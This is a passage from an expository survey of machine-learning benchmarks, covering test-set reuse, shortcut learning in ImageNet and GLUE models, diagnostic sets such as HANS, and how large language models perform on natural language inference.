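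Fregonara and colleagues directly tested what happens when models are tuned on the test set. They trained 36,000 models on CIFAR-10, three language tasks and a small variant of MNIST. For each type of model, they tried 30 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and chose the best using either separate validation data or the test set itself. Choosing on the test set inflated scores only mildly and barely changed the ranking when every model had the same advantage. Comparing a model tuned on the test set with one that was not would still be unfair. The experiment covers a single round of 30 tries, far less than a decade of competition, but its results are consistent with what happened on the rebuilt tests.

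These benchmarks therefore remained useful for comparing models after a decade of reuse. This may not hold for benchmarks that report many scores at once, because *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) proves that reacting only to clear improvements protects much less against overfitting as the number of criteria grows.

### What a copy of the test cannot check

A new test set that closely reproduces an old one also reproduces its faults. The new CIFAR-10 test has the same excess of stealth bombers as the old one, and the new ImageNet test uses the same 1,000 categories, some of them poorly defined. Workers often confused "nail", meaning the metal fastener, with fingernails, for example. A shortcut that works on the old Flickr photographs will probably work on the new ones too, and the ranking will look just as stable.

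Freiesleben and Zezulka distinguish three conclusions drawn from an ImageNet score. The first is about how a model will do on more images of the same kind, and the rebuilt tests mostly support it, at least for comparing models. The second is that better ImageNet models are better at other image-classification problems, and the third is that the field is getting better at image classification in general. Neither of these two follows from results on new Flickr photographs sorted into the same classes. To test them, researchers had to try the models on other kinds of images and other tasks.

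## ImageNet models on other images and tasks

A rebuilt test keeps most of the old shortcuts, so researchers had to alter the images deliberately to find those shortcuts. Others tried ImageNet models on new tasks to see whether ten years of rising scores had produced anything useful outside ImageNet.

### Rules that pass the test and fail elsewhere

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, sort the decision rules that a network might learn by the data they work on. Many possible rules fail even on the training data. Some fit the training data but fail on new examples from the same source, which is ordinary overfitting. Shortcuts are rules that also work on those new examples, which are the standard test, but fail on data of a different kind. The intended rule works on all three kinds of data.

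In one demonstration, researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout. When position no longer matched the category, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to classify by position instead of shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original pictures, since the moons were smaller than the stars.

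Shortcuts also occur in practical work. One network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognize which hospital a scan came from, for example by a metal token visible in the image, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others.

Competitors have little reason to remove a shortcut that raises their score, and may not know that it is there.

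### Texture and shape

ImageNet was supposed to measure object recognition, which people do mainly by shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 pictures in which shape and texture disagreed, such as a cat with elephant skin, and showed them to people and to four ImageNet networks. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's answers matched the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

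The three networks that came after AlexNet all scored higher on ImageNet and relied more on texture. Four networks are too few to establish a trend, but competition had clearly not pushed them towards shape. Higher scores didn't require that shift, because texture is enough to identify the objects in many ImageNet images. A network that could only combine evidence from patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the outline of most objects, reached 70.0% top-5 accuracy, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

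The bias toward texture came largely from the data. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the ImageNet pictures in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures classified by shape 81% of the time. They trained another ResNet-50 on both the original and repainted pictures, then further on the originals alone. Its ImageNet accuracy was 76.7%, compared with the usual 76.1%, which alone would have given little reason to adopt the change. But using it raised the score on Pascal VOC, a benchmark for locating objects in a picture, from 70.7 to 75.1.

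These four networks date from 2012 to 2015 and were trained on ImageNet alone. The percentages don't apply to today's image models, which are trained on far larger and more varied datasets.

### ObjectNet

Models can also use backgrounds and camera angles as shortcuts. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid people to photograph household objects in their own homes. A phone app gave them instructions chosen at random from four kinds of room, 50 object rotations and three camera viewpoints. The test set has 50,000 photographs of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet categories. Its license forbids training on the photographs.

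On the categories the two datasets share, six networks from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. ResNet-152 got 29% of the ObjectNet images right. People got about 95%, although only seven took part and their task was somewhat different: they named the objects present in a scene. Networks with higher ImageNet scores also did better on ObjectNet, but the gap between the two scores stayed about as large as AlexNet's.

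The drop is better established than its causes. Barbu and colleagues attribute most of it to the unusual rooms, rotations and viewpoints. They report accuracy gaps between the best and worst conditions of 15 points for rooms, 20 for rotations and 15 for viewpoints. But they ranked the conditions separately for each kind of object before averaging, so part of each gap is due to chance. With only about 40 photographs of each kind of object in each kind of room, chance alone could produce a large part of a 15-point gap.

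Clutter explains some of the drop. In *ObjectNet Dataset*, Borji (2020) drew a box around the target object in each of the 18,574 photographs from the shared categories and gave the networks only the contents of the box. Accuracy was then about 10 points higher than Barbu and colleagues had reported. For bananas, it rose from 27% on whole pictures to 70% on cropped ones. Borji also found some wrong labels and some objects that people could hardly recognize. Even on generous assumptions, a gap of at least 15 points remained.

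ImageNet's pictures are also unusually typical of their categories, because people who select pictures by eye favor standard views. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt studied a version of ImageNet made of web images selected by their captions alone. Models trained on ImageNet did much worse on this version than on the original.

### Better ImageNet models on other datasets

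A network that misidentifies an overturned chair may still be a better starting point than its predecessors for recognizing birds or food. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le tested 16 networks with ImageNet accuracies from 71.6% to 80.8% on 12 other datasets, including images of food, flowers, aircraft and textures.

The researchers used each network in three ways. When they left the network unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its output, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on the other datasets was 0.99. When they continued training the whole network on each new dataset (fine-tuning), it was 0.96. When they kept only the network's design and trained it from scratch, the correlation was 0.55 overall, 0.86 on the five larger datasets and 0.29 on the seven with fewer than 10,000 training pictures. All of these correlations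 use accuracy averaged over several datasets, which smooths out variation in a network's results on individual datasets.

Network designs that did better on ImageNet also did better on a dataset of 196 car models, even though training on ImageNet first hardly helped there. A network called Inception v4 reached 92.7% accuracy when trained from scratch and 93.3% when trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned.

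The correlation of 0.99 depended on training all the networks on ImageNet in the same way. When Kornblith and colleagues used the published versions, they found no significant correlation for the simple classifiers. The cause was a handful of training choices, such as dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Together these choices changed ImageNet accuracy by less than a point, mostly for the better, but reduced accuracy on the other datasets by about as much as replacing the best of the 16 networks with the worst. Competition on ImageNet had therefore favored some changes that lowered accuracy on other datasets, although fine-tuning removed most of the loss.

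### Would another benchmark have picked the same designs?

In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) asked whether the field would have kept the same designs if it had competed on a very different dataset. They built one with 1,000 categories, none of them in ImageNet, and 1,000 training pictures in each. A program chose the pictures from LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion captioned web images, by comparing captions with dictionary definitions. Nobody checked the results, so many labels are wrong. The two datasets look different enough that a network trained to tell them apart was right 97% of the time.

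Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine well-known designs from scratch on the new data, from AlexNet to the more recent Vision Transformer and ConvNeXt. They fixed an equal tuning budget for every design in advance, because they knew what ranking to expect and might otherwise have kept adjusting a network until it reached its expected rank.

The nine designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, and on both datasets the best design was right about 1.5 times as often as AlexNet. The designs' improvements over AlexNet on the two datasets had a correlation of 0.99.

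This is strong evidence that the main advances in network design were not specific to ImageNet's categories or its careful labeling. It is weaker evidence about the many smaller changes, because Salaudeen and Hardt chose designs that had become popular, and a design that worked only on ImageNet would probably not have become popular. The evidence is also limited because ImageNot, like ImageNet, consists of pictures from the web.

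### Six practical datasets

Pictures from the web were a special case. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) fine-tuned 19 networks, with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%, on six datasets that experts had collected for a practical purpose. Four of the datasets came from Kaggle competitions.

The networks that were weakest on ImageNet also did worst on these tasks, so the early progress on ImageNet carried over. Among networks above 70% on ImageNet, further progress there brought much smaller gains on these tasks. The last column of the table shows how much the fitted line rises, on a scale of 0 to 100, for ten more points of ImageNet accuracy.

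| Dataset | Task | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | Gain per ten ImageNet points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech Camera Traps | Identify wild animals | 0.17 | 1.1 |
| APTOS 2019 | Grade eye damage from diabetes | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| Human Protein Atlas | Locate proteins in microscope images | 0.26 | 2.9 |
| SIIM-ISIC | Detect melanoma, a skin cancer | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| Cassava Leaf Disease | Diagnose plant diseases | 0.12 | 0.2 |
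| EuroSAT | Classify land use from satellite images | 0.05 | 0.0 |

With so few networks, none of these correlations is clearly different from zero, so even the larger gains on animals and proteins are uncertain.

Saturation explains the satellite result, since every network above 60% on ImageNet got more than 98.5% there. It doesn't explain the eye-scan result, because those scores had plenty of room to improve. They measure agreement with doctors' grades, with 1 as perfect agreement, and the Kaggle winners reached 0.936. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt raised their own networks' scores by at least 0.03 with larger images, extra data and more varied distortions of the training pictures, rather than with better ImageNet designs. After these changes, ResNet-50 scored 0.896 and the larger ResNet-152, which is better on ImageNet, scored 0.890.

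Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt attribute the contrast with the earlier study to the source of the images. All 12 datasets in that study came from the web, often through the same search engines and photo sites as ImageNet. The practical datasets came from microscopes, clinics, satellites and cameras strapped to trees. The number of categories and the amount of training data don't seem to explain the difference, because CIFAR-10 has only ten categories and still showed a strong correlation when they tested it in their own setup.

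Visual similarity to ImageNet doesn't fully explain these results, however. Microscope images of proteins showed the largest gain even though they look nothing like ImageNet, while ordinary photographs of cassava leaves showed almost none. Six datasets are too few to explain why. On every task except the saturated satellite one, results on the other practical datasets predicted a network's accuracy better than ImageNet alone did. So these tasks have something in common that ImageNet doesn't measure, and a benchmark built from them might have led the field to keep different changes.

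### Learning from the whole web

In 2021 the loss of accuracy on unfamiliar pictures shrank sharply with CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match 400 million web images with their captions. CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing it with the names of the possible categories, so it can be tested on ImageNet without having trained on ImageNet's labels.

Since better ImageNet models usually do better on other test sets too, a fair comparison has to allow for ImageNet accuracy. Researchers do so by fitting a line β to ordinary ImageNet models, which predicts accuracy on the new test from accuracy on the old one. The effective robustness of a model f is the amount by which it beats the prediction:

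ρ(f) = acc_new(f) − β(acc_old(f))

The line for the rebuilt ImageNet test predicts that a model with 76% on the old images will get about 64% on the new ones. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that CLIP models lose only about 6 points on this test. A CLIP model with 76% would get about 70%, which is 6 points above the prediction, and this difference is called its effective robustness. CLIP models also do better than predicted on ObjectNet and on sketches and artworks of ImageNet's categories. Years of work on better training methods had not achieved this.

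CLIP's advantage in effective robustness came mainly from the greater variety of its training pictures. Captions helped only indirectly, by making it possible to use that variety without paying people to label everything. To test the effect of captions, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet training pictures. They trained some networks on the pictures with this text, as in CLIP, and others on the same pictures with ordinary labels. The networks trained with the text were no more robust. The number of pictures does not explain CLIP's advantage either, because earlier experiments had shown that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged.

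*Combined Scaling for Zero-shot Transfer Learning* (2021) describes a successor called BASIC and finds that the more accurate models of this kind are also more robust. Extrapolating the curve suggests that the gap would vanish at about 91% accuracy on ImageNet.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, reports that training the model further on ImageNet raised its ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points but slightly lowered its average accuracy on the other test sets. Accuracy rose noticeably on the rebuilt ImageNet test and fell on several less similar tests, so anyone using only the rebuilt test to check progress would have missed the loss.

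CLIP's developers described it as an attempt to "circumvent the problem" by training on so much data that nothing would be unfamiliar, not as a fix for the underlying weakness. But the training data contained almost no images like the handwritten digits in MNIST, and CLIP classified only 88% of those digits correctly. The worst entry on the 1999 MNIST leaderboard, a simple linear classifier, had the same accuracy.

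Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt found that, after fine-tuning, a large CLIP model beat all their earlier networks on four of the six practical datasets. They also compared networks of the same design to separate the effect of CLIP's wider training data from that of a larger model. The data helped with animals, proteins and cassava leaves, but its effect on the other three tasks was less clear.

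## GLUE and SuperGLUE: scores above human level, failures on diagnostic sets

In 2018, researchers from New York University, the University of Washington and DeepMind released GLUE, a benchmark of English language understanding. It came with a diagnostic set, a small collection of examples built to reveal which skills a model lacks. Within about a year, the best models scored above an estimate of human performance on the benchmark but remained far below people on the diagnostic set.

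### Nine tasks and one average

| Task | What a model must decide | Training examples | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is this sentence grammatical? | 8,500 | 1,000 |
| SST-2 | Is this sentence from a movie review positive or negative? | 67,000 | 1,800 |
| MRPC | Do these two news sentences mean the same? | 3,700 | 1,700 |
| STS-B | How similar are these two sentences, from 1 to 5? | 7,000 | 1,400 |
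| QQP | Do these two questions from the website Quora mean the same? | 364,000 | 391,000 |
| MNLI | Does the first sentence imply the second, contradict it, or neither? | 393,000 | 20,000 |
| QNLI | Does this Wikipedia sentence answer this question? | 105,000 | 5,400 |
| RTE | Does the first text imply the second? | 2,500 | 3,000 |
| WNLI | Does a sentence imply the version in which a particular noun replaces its pronoun? | 634 | 146 |

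*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) took all nine of its datasets from earlier work. A team entered by running its model on the test questions and uploading the model's answers to a website, which calculated a score for each task. For four of the tasks, including MNLI and WNLI, nobody had published the correct answers, so competitors couldn't train on them.

The leaderboard ranked models by the average of their nine task scores. Each task had the same weight regardless of how many test examples it had, so one more correct answer on WNLI raised the average about as much as 2,700 more correct answers on QQP.

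The designers wanted to reward general methods. Entrants could use any kind of model, and several tasks had so little training data that a model would need knowledge from elsewhere to do well.

### The climb past the human estimate

Pretraining turned out to be the best way to bring in that knowledge. BERT, which Google released in late 2018, first learned to fill in the 15% of words that were hidden in a large body of ordinary text, which nobody had to label by hand. The developers then fine-tuned it separately on each task's training examples.

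*SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) gives average scores on GLUE. The strongest baseline trained on each task separately, with no pretraining beyond single words, scored 63.7. A system based on ELMo, an early method for pretraining on whole sentences, reached 66.5. OpenAI's GPT reached 72.8, BERT 80.2, and XLNet 88.4 by July 2019, above the human estimate of 87.1.

That estimate comes from Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, who called it conservative. They gave crowdworkers short instructions and 20 examples for each task, then took the majority answer of five workers on up to 500 test questions. BERT was trained on the full training data, which included 364,000 question pairs for QQP. Its answers matched the official QQP answers 89.3% of the time, compared with 80.4% for the crowdworkers. Nangia and Bowman found it hard to write short instructions that matched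 the QQP labels, so part of BERT's lead probably came from fitting the dataset's conventions more closely. When they fine-tuned BERT on no more than 500 examples per task, its average score fell from 80.5 to 68.5.

WNLI, the smallest task, also had a large effect on the comparison. In May 2019 the best model averaged 83.9, and no system did better on WNLI than the 65.1% that comes from always giving the more common answer. Some papers dismissed the task as broken, although people got 95.9%. Researchers then found a way to generate extra training examples for it, and accuracy rose to 90.4%. A gain of that size on one of nine tasks adds 2.8 points to the average, more than half of the rise from 83.9 to 88.4. Without that gain, the average would still have been below the human estimate.

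GLUE was now close to saturation, and Wang and colleagues had already prepared a successor, SuperGLUE. They asked other researchers to propose tasks, received about 30 proposals, and dropped those that were too easy for a BERT model or too hard for people without long training. Eight tasks remained, including two from GLUE. In one of the eight, the model is given a text saying that Mark told Pete lies about himself, which Pete put in a book, and that "he" should have been more truthful. The model must determine whether "he" means Pete.

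A model passed the human estimate on SuperGLUE less than two years after the benchmark's release. *DeBERTa* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes a Microsoft model with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) that averaged 89.9, just above the human estimate of 89.8. A combination of several such models led the leaderboard with 90.3 in January 2021. These differences are too small to establish that the models were better than people, even at these tasks. Three of the test sets had only 146, 250 and 500 questions. If every task score were a simple accuracy near 90%, the average would have a standard error of about half a point. A higher average also doesn't mean that the model beat people on every task, as Stanford HAI's *2021 AI Index Report* (2021) notes.

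### What the average hid

GLUE's diagnostic set has 1,100 examples, which Wang and colleagues tagged using 33 categories of linguistic or factual knowledge. Each is a pair of sentences, and the model must decide whether the first implies the second. For example, "I have never seen a hummingbird" implies "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying", but the second doesn't imply the first. The sentences in a pair are nearly identical, so a model can't do well by noticing that they are about the same subject.

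On GLUE's diagnostic set, a perfect score is 1 and uninformed guessing scores 0. By July 2019 the best model had reached 0.42, while six language researchers who labeled a sample of the set averaged 0.80.

Models at first did poorly on double negation, as in the hummingbird sentences, but improved as leaderboard scores rose. They remained near or below chance on sentences with "or" and on a pattern called downward monotonicity. Normally a specific statement implies a more general one, so if people have set the time of a meeting, they have considered it. Negation reverses the direction, so if they have not considered the time, they have not set it. A model that always applies the normal direction will consistently get such cases wrong, and can therefore score below chance.

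Wang and colleagues picked the diagnostic examples by hand to cover interesting phenomena, and warned that the scores would not indicate how well a model does in practice. They recommended using the set to compare models rather than to compare one phenomenon with another.

### Guessing the answer from one sentence

The diagnostic set uses natural language inference questions, as MNLI does. Each question has two sentences, a premise followed by a hypothesis. The task is to determine whether, if the premise is true, the hypothesis must be true (entailment), must be false (contradiction), or could be either (neutral). Four of GLUE's nine tasks were of this kind, because answering seems to require understanding both sentences.

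In 2018 two groups of researchers found that a program could often guess the answer without seeing the premise, because of how people had written the data. MNLI's makers showed crowdworkers a premise and asked for one hypothesis of each type. An easy way to write a contradiction is to negate the premise. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) gives the example of a premise about a differential that "compounds to a hefty sum over time", with the hypothesis "The differential will not grow". Words such as "not" and "never" therefore became clues that the answer was contradiction.

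*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) reports that a simple classifier that counts words and word pairs in the hypothesis scores 54.3% on MNLI. Guessing among the three answers would give about 33%. The classifier isn't given the premise, so it can't be using inference. Wang and colleagues knew of this problem and checked their diagnostic set for it. Two classifiers given only the hypothesis scored 32.7% and 36.4% there, about chance.

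Hiding the test answers did not stop models from using these clues. The same habits shaped the training and test sentences, so a shortcut such as a rule about "not" works on both.

### HANS

Other shortcuts use both sentences. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models were judging entailment by how many words the sentences shared. They described three such rules and counted how often each gave the right answer in MNLI's training data.

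| Rule: answer "entailment" if the hypothesis is... | Pair on which the rule fails | Training cases where it works | Training cases where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| made up of words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 | 261 |
| an unbroken stretch of the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. | 1,274 | 72 |
| a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. | 1,004 | 58 |

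Each rule is a special case of the one above it, so the first row includes the other two. The word-overlap rule is right in 89% of the cases where it applies. Of its 261 failures, 133 have a negation in the premise that is missing from the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle those by adding a second shortcut for negation and keeping the first. That leaves 128 of almost 393,000 examples as evidence that word order matters.

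McCoy and colleagues then built HANS, a diagnostic set on which models that follow these rules must fail. They wrote 30 sentence templates and generated 1,000 examples from each. The rules give the wrong answer in half of the examples and the right one in the rest. The vocabulary is simple, and each noun can plausibly be the subject or object of the verbs, so a model can't solve an example by noticing that the hypothesis is absurd.

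Four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, were almost always right on HANS when the answer was entailment. When it was not, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, although random guessing would give 50%. BERT got 84% of the ordinary MNLI test right, but it got 0% on the HANS template with pairs like "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge", where the first sentence doesn't imply the second. It did better on some other templates, reaching 49% on clauses that begin with "if".

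The examples are harder for people than MNLI is. Crowdworkers got 76% of a sample right, and three linguists averaged 97%. The crowdworkers scored about the same on both halves, 75% and 77%, so unlike the models, they were not following the overlap rules.

McCoy and colleagues also showed that the training data was largely responsible for the failures on HANS. They retrained the models with 30,000 added examples, which were built from the HANS templates but did not appear in HANS. BERT and two other models then did very well on HANS. The fourth model ignores word order by design, so it could not learn some of the distinctions.

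### Improvement without competition on HANS

Larger models with more pretraining soon did better on HANS without being trained for it. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned several models on MNLI and tested them on both MNLI and HANS. One of these models, RoBERTa, has the same design as BERT but was pretrained on ten times as much text.

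| Model | MNLI | HANS, both halves |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pretraining | 67.9% | 49.9% |
| BERT-base, from the original HANS study | 84.0% | 53.8% |
| BERT-base, with longer fine-tuning | 84.5% | 62.5% |
| BERT-large | 86.2% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4% | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1% | 77.1% |

A model that answers "entailment" every time gets 50% on HANS, so a score of 53.8% is close to complete failure on the difficult half.

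BERT-base reached its final MNLI accuracy after about three passes through the training data, but its HANS accuracy kept rising until around the tenth, so a researcher who watched only the MNLI score would have stopped fine-tuning too early.

The improvement depended on the few training examples that contradict the overlap rule. Tu and colleagues counted 727 of these by their own method. When they removed the non-entailment examples with the highest overlap, most pretrained models fell to near-chance accuracy on HANS. Removing the same number of random examples did not cause this drop. Pretraining therefore helped models learn from rare counterexamples, but did not let them work out the correct rule without any.

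Accuracy improved much less on a second diagnostic set, PAWS, so improvement on one shortcut was a poor guide to improvement on another. PAWS tests models trained on QQP with pairs such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?", which have the same words but different meanings. Accuracy was 36.1% for BERT-base and 42.6% for RoBERTa-base. QQP has only 247 counterexamples of this type, and PAWS sentences are longer and more complex than those in HANS. Even with almost 12,000 PAWS examples to train on, the models struggled to reach 90%, whereas they quickly reached 100% with the same number of HANS examples.

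### Do diagnostic sets exaggerate?

A diagnostic set can make a shortcut look more harmful than it is in ordinary text. Joshi and colleagues compared HANS with the MNLI examples in which more than 80% of the hypothesis words also occur in the premise.

| Model | HANS, entailment | HANS, no entailment | MNLI with high overlap, entailment | MNLI with high overlap, no entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
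| BERT-base | 99.2% | 12.9% | 96.4% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.9% | 56.2% | 97.1% | 93.6% |

RoBERTa-large could not get 93.6% in the last column if it answered "entailment" whenever the sentences shared most of their words. Joshi and colleagues point out that HANS also requires knowledge of constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as the passive voice or sentences like "Probably the artists saw the authors". A model may fail such an example because it misunderstands "probably", rather than because it relies on word overlap.

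They also argue that a good model should give some weight to word overlap. "An actor paid a doctor" does not entail "A teacher paid a doctor", because "teacher" is a new word. Models go wrong when they treat overlap as sufficient for entailment.

However, the natural examples may be too easy. The 80% threshold allows a new word in the hypothesis, and that word could be "not", which is a clue to the label. The MNLI examples also come from the same crowdworkers as the training data. HANS is better evidence of what a model can't do, but the MNLI subset gives a better idea of how often relying on overlap matters on text like MNLI. RoBERTa-large relied on overlap much less than BERT-base on both measures.

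### Old failures and new models

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, argued that researchers had begun to understate what language models could do, often by citing the failures of old models as if they applied to new ones. Bowman, who helped create both GLUE and SuperGLUE, did not deny that hype was also a problem.

The main example is SQuAD, a benchmark that has models answer questions about short Wikipedia passages. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang automatically added distracting sentences to the passages. The additions did not fool people, but the models' scores fell sharply. The scores below measure how much a model's answers overlap with the correct ones, from 0 to 100, for the original passages and two altered versions.

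| Model | Year | Original SQuAD | Altered, harder version | Altered, easier version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet (several models combined) | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT-base | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet-base | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

Errors on the altered passages fell by about half in two years. Yet papers continued to cite the 2017 result as a weakness of "current deep learning systems", without mentioning that the models tested had no pretraining. Bowman also sampled ten papers from a 2021 conference, all analyzing pretrained models. None studied a model newer than summer 2019, and five studied only BERT. Results could differ greatly between generations of models. On SuperGLUE's pronoun task, BERT did slightly worse than chance when given only a few examples, while DeBERTa got 96%.

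The table supports Bowman's complaint about citations, but it also shows that XLNet still lost 12 to 20 points when someone added a distracting sentence.

Bowman also objected to test sets built by searching for examples that a particular model gets wrong. That model will score zero on such a set by construction, and similar models will do badly too, however capable they are. Since people disagree about some examples, one could even build a set on which a careful person scores zero. The objection applies to Adversarial NLI (ANLI), for which crowdworkers wrote hypotheses to fool strong models. It applies less to HANS, which was built to test whether models relied on suspected shortcuts, so models could have passed it.

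The habit that Bowman criticized has continued. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes language models as far from human performance on general inference, citing tests of BERT, RoBERTa and the 2023 model Llama 2. *UNMASK* (2026) confirms BERT's own failure with a new run in which BERT-base scored 84.6% on MNLI but only 9.5% on the HANS examples where word overlap misleads. That result doesn't show how later models perform.

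### Large language models on the same tests

Recent large language models can answer these questions from instructions alone, or with a few examples in the prompt, without learning from MNLI's 393,000 training pairs. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 91% on MNLI and 82% on HANS with no examples. The paper's own fine-tuned BERT scored 52% on HANS, and it cites an earlier result of 75% for ChatGPT-3.5. GPT-4o's score on HANS was above the crowdworkers' 76% but below the linguists' 97%.

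The same experiment shows that a diagnostic score can also rise for a bad reason. Min and colleagues gave GPT-4o a formal diagram of each sentence's meaning along with the text. Its HANS score rose to 87%, but its MNLI score fell to 75%. The diagrams exaggerated small differences between sentences and made the model more likely to reject an inference. That tendency helped on HANS, where many examples have a small but decisive difference.

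Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, found that MNLI still separated larger models from smaller ones, but that the best model's remaining errors were mostly on ambiguous questions. They looked at 40 answers that counted as errors for the largest Llama 3.1 model (405 billion parameters), and all 40 were to questions on which people might reasonably disagree. In one, the premise is that the US could annex Cuba but "they wouldn't like that a bit", and the hypothesis is that annexing Cuba is a great idea. Of 100 people, 69 called this a contradiction and 31, like the model, called it neutral. On ANLI, the best models still scored below 70%, leaving more room for improvement, although Bowman's objection makes that number hard to interpret.

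Madaan and colleagues also looked for contamination. They trained two models from scratch and compared scores on the full test sets with scores on the questions that did not overlap with the training text. Contamination had almost no effect on the scores.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis carried out the most direct test of whether modern models still use label clues, in November 2026. They removed all nouns from the sentences, which often makes a question impossible for a person to answer, and measured how much of a model's advantage over chance remained:

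R = 100 × (accuracy without nouns − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

A model that scores 89% on MNLI and keeps 70% of its advantage over chance when the nouns are removed (an R of 70) would still score about 72% without them. The tests covered eight large language models and some older fine-tuned models. Every model that answered directly kept 36 to 72% of its advantage on MNLI, but only 14 to 29% on ANLI, where the writers had left fewer clues. Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, kept about the same share on both, though its result comes from only 400 questions per task.

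The models might have memorized MNLI questions from their pretraining data. To rule this out, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made 368 new examples, mostly based on Wikipedia text from after September 1, 2026. Some imitated MNLI's style, including its clues, and others avoided the best-known clues. With nouns removed, all eight models kept more of their advantage on the MNLI-style examples (50 to 75%) than on the others (37 to 57%). When the researchers instead kept only nouns and verbs, which removed words such as "not", the order reversed for all seven models tested. No model had seen these sentences, so memorization can't explain the differences.

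With their words intact, the eight models got 93 to 98% of the examples without clues right. So these models can draw the inference without a shortcut, but can also use a shortcut when there is one. A high MNLI score doesn't show which of the two a model did. The exact percentages matter less than the consistent difference between the two styles, because the new examples were fairly easy, two other language models wrote most of them, and usually only one volunteer checked each.

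The source of GLUE's data produced the same clues in the training data, the test data and the new imitations of 2026. This fault is better documented than the one in a common retelling of GLUE's history, which *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) presents as a cautionary tale about models that fitted the peculiarities of a finite test set. That would be adaptive overfitting, and a fresh test from the same source would expose it.

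### What GLUE selected for

Competition on GLUE favored pretraining, a general method. The same procedure, with small adjustments, raised scores on tasks as different as judging grammar and identifying equivalent questions. It also raised scores on HANS and the altered SQuAD passages, which did not count toward the GLUE average. According to Stanford HAI, Google began using BERT in its search engine in late 2019 and reported a significant improvement in its internal quality measures, and Microsoft announced that it was using BERT in Bing. These are the companies' own accounts, but their products could have suffered if the gains had been confined to the benchmark.

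GLUE made it obvious, across nine tasks at once, that pretraining methods were outperforming the alternatives, and this gave other researchers a reason to adopt them. But GLUE didn't produce pretraining by itself. Researchers had developed ELMo before the leaderboard existed, and larger models and more data drove much of the later rise in scores.

The scores also depended on fine-tuning, in which models learned the conventions of each dataset. *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (2024) reports that DeBERTa, which had passed the human estimate on SuperGLUE, scored 68.4 with one example in the prompt and no fine-tuning. That was more than 20 points below its fine-tuned score and close to the 68.9 of GPT-3, a much larger model. Some of the gain from fine-tuning comes from learning better what each task requires, which is useful, and some probably comes from clues like those in MNLI.

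Competitors had almost nothing to gain by removing shortcuts. When McCoy and colleagues corrected most of BERT's errors on HANS, its MNLI accuracy rose from 84.1% to 84.4%, which would have raised its GLUE average by about 0.03 points. In the *UNMASK* experiments, a training method that discourages shortcuts raised accuracy on the misleading overlap examples from 9.5% to 54.3% but lowered MNLI accuracy by 0.9 points. A team that kept only changes that raised its GLUE score would have rejected this method.

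GLUE's organizers required every entrant to submit answers for the diagnostic set and displayed the results beside the leaderboard, but didn't count them in the ranking. Counting them would have given teams a reason to fix the failures, but also to train for the diagnostic set itself. McCoy and colleagues' experiments suggest how such training could have gone wrong. When they added most of the HANS templates to the training data but left out the passive sentences that do imply their hypotheses, BERT got 0% on those sentences. The training data included many passive sentences with the opposite answer, and BERT had apparently learned to give that answer for all of them.

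## GSM8K and Chatbot Arena: leaked questions and selected scores

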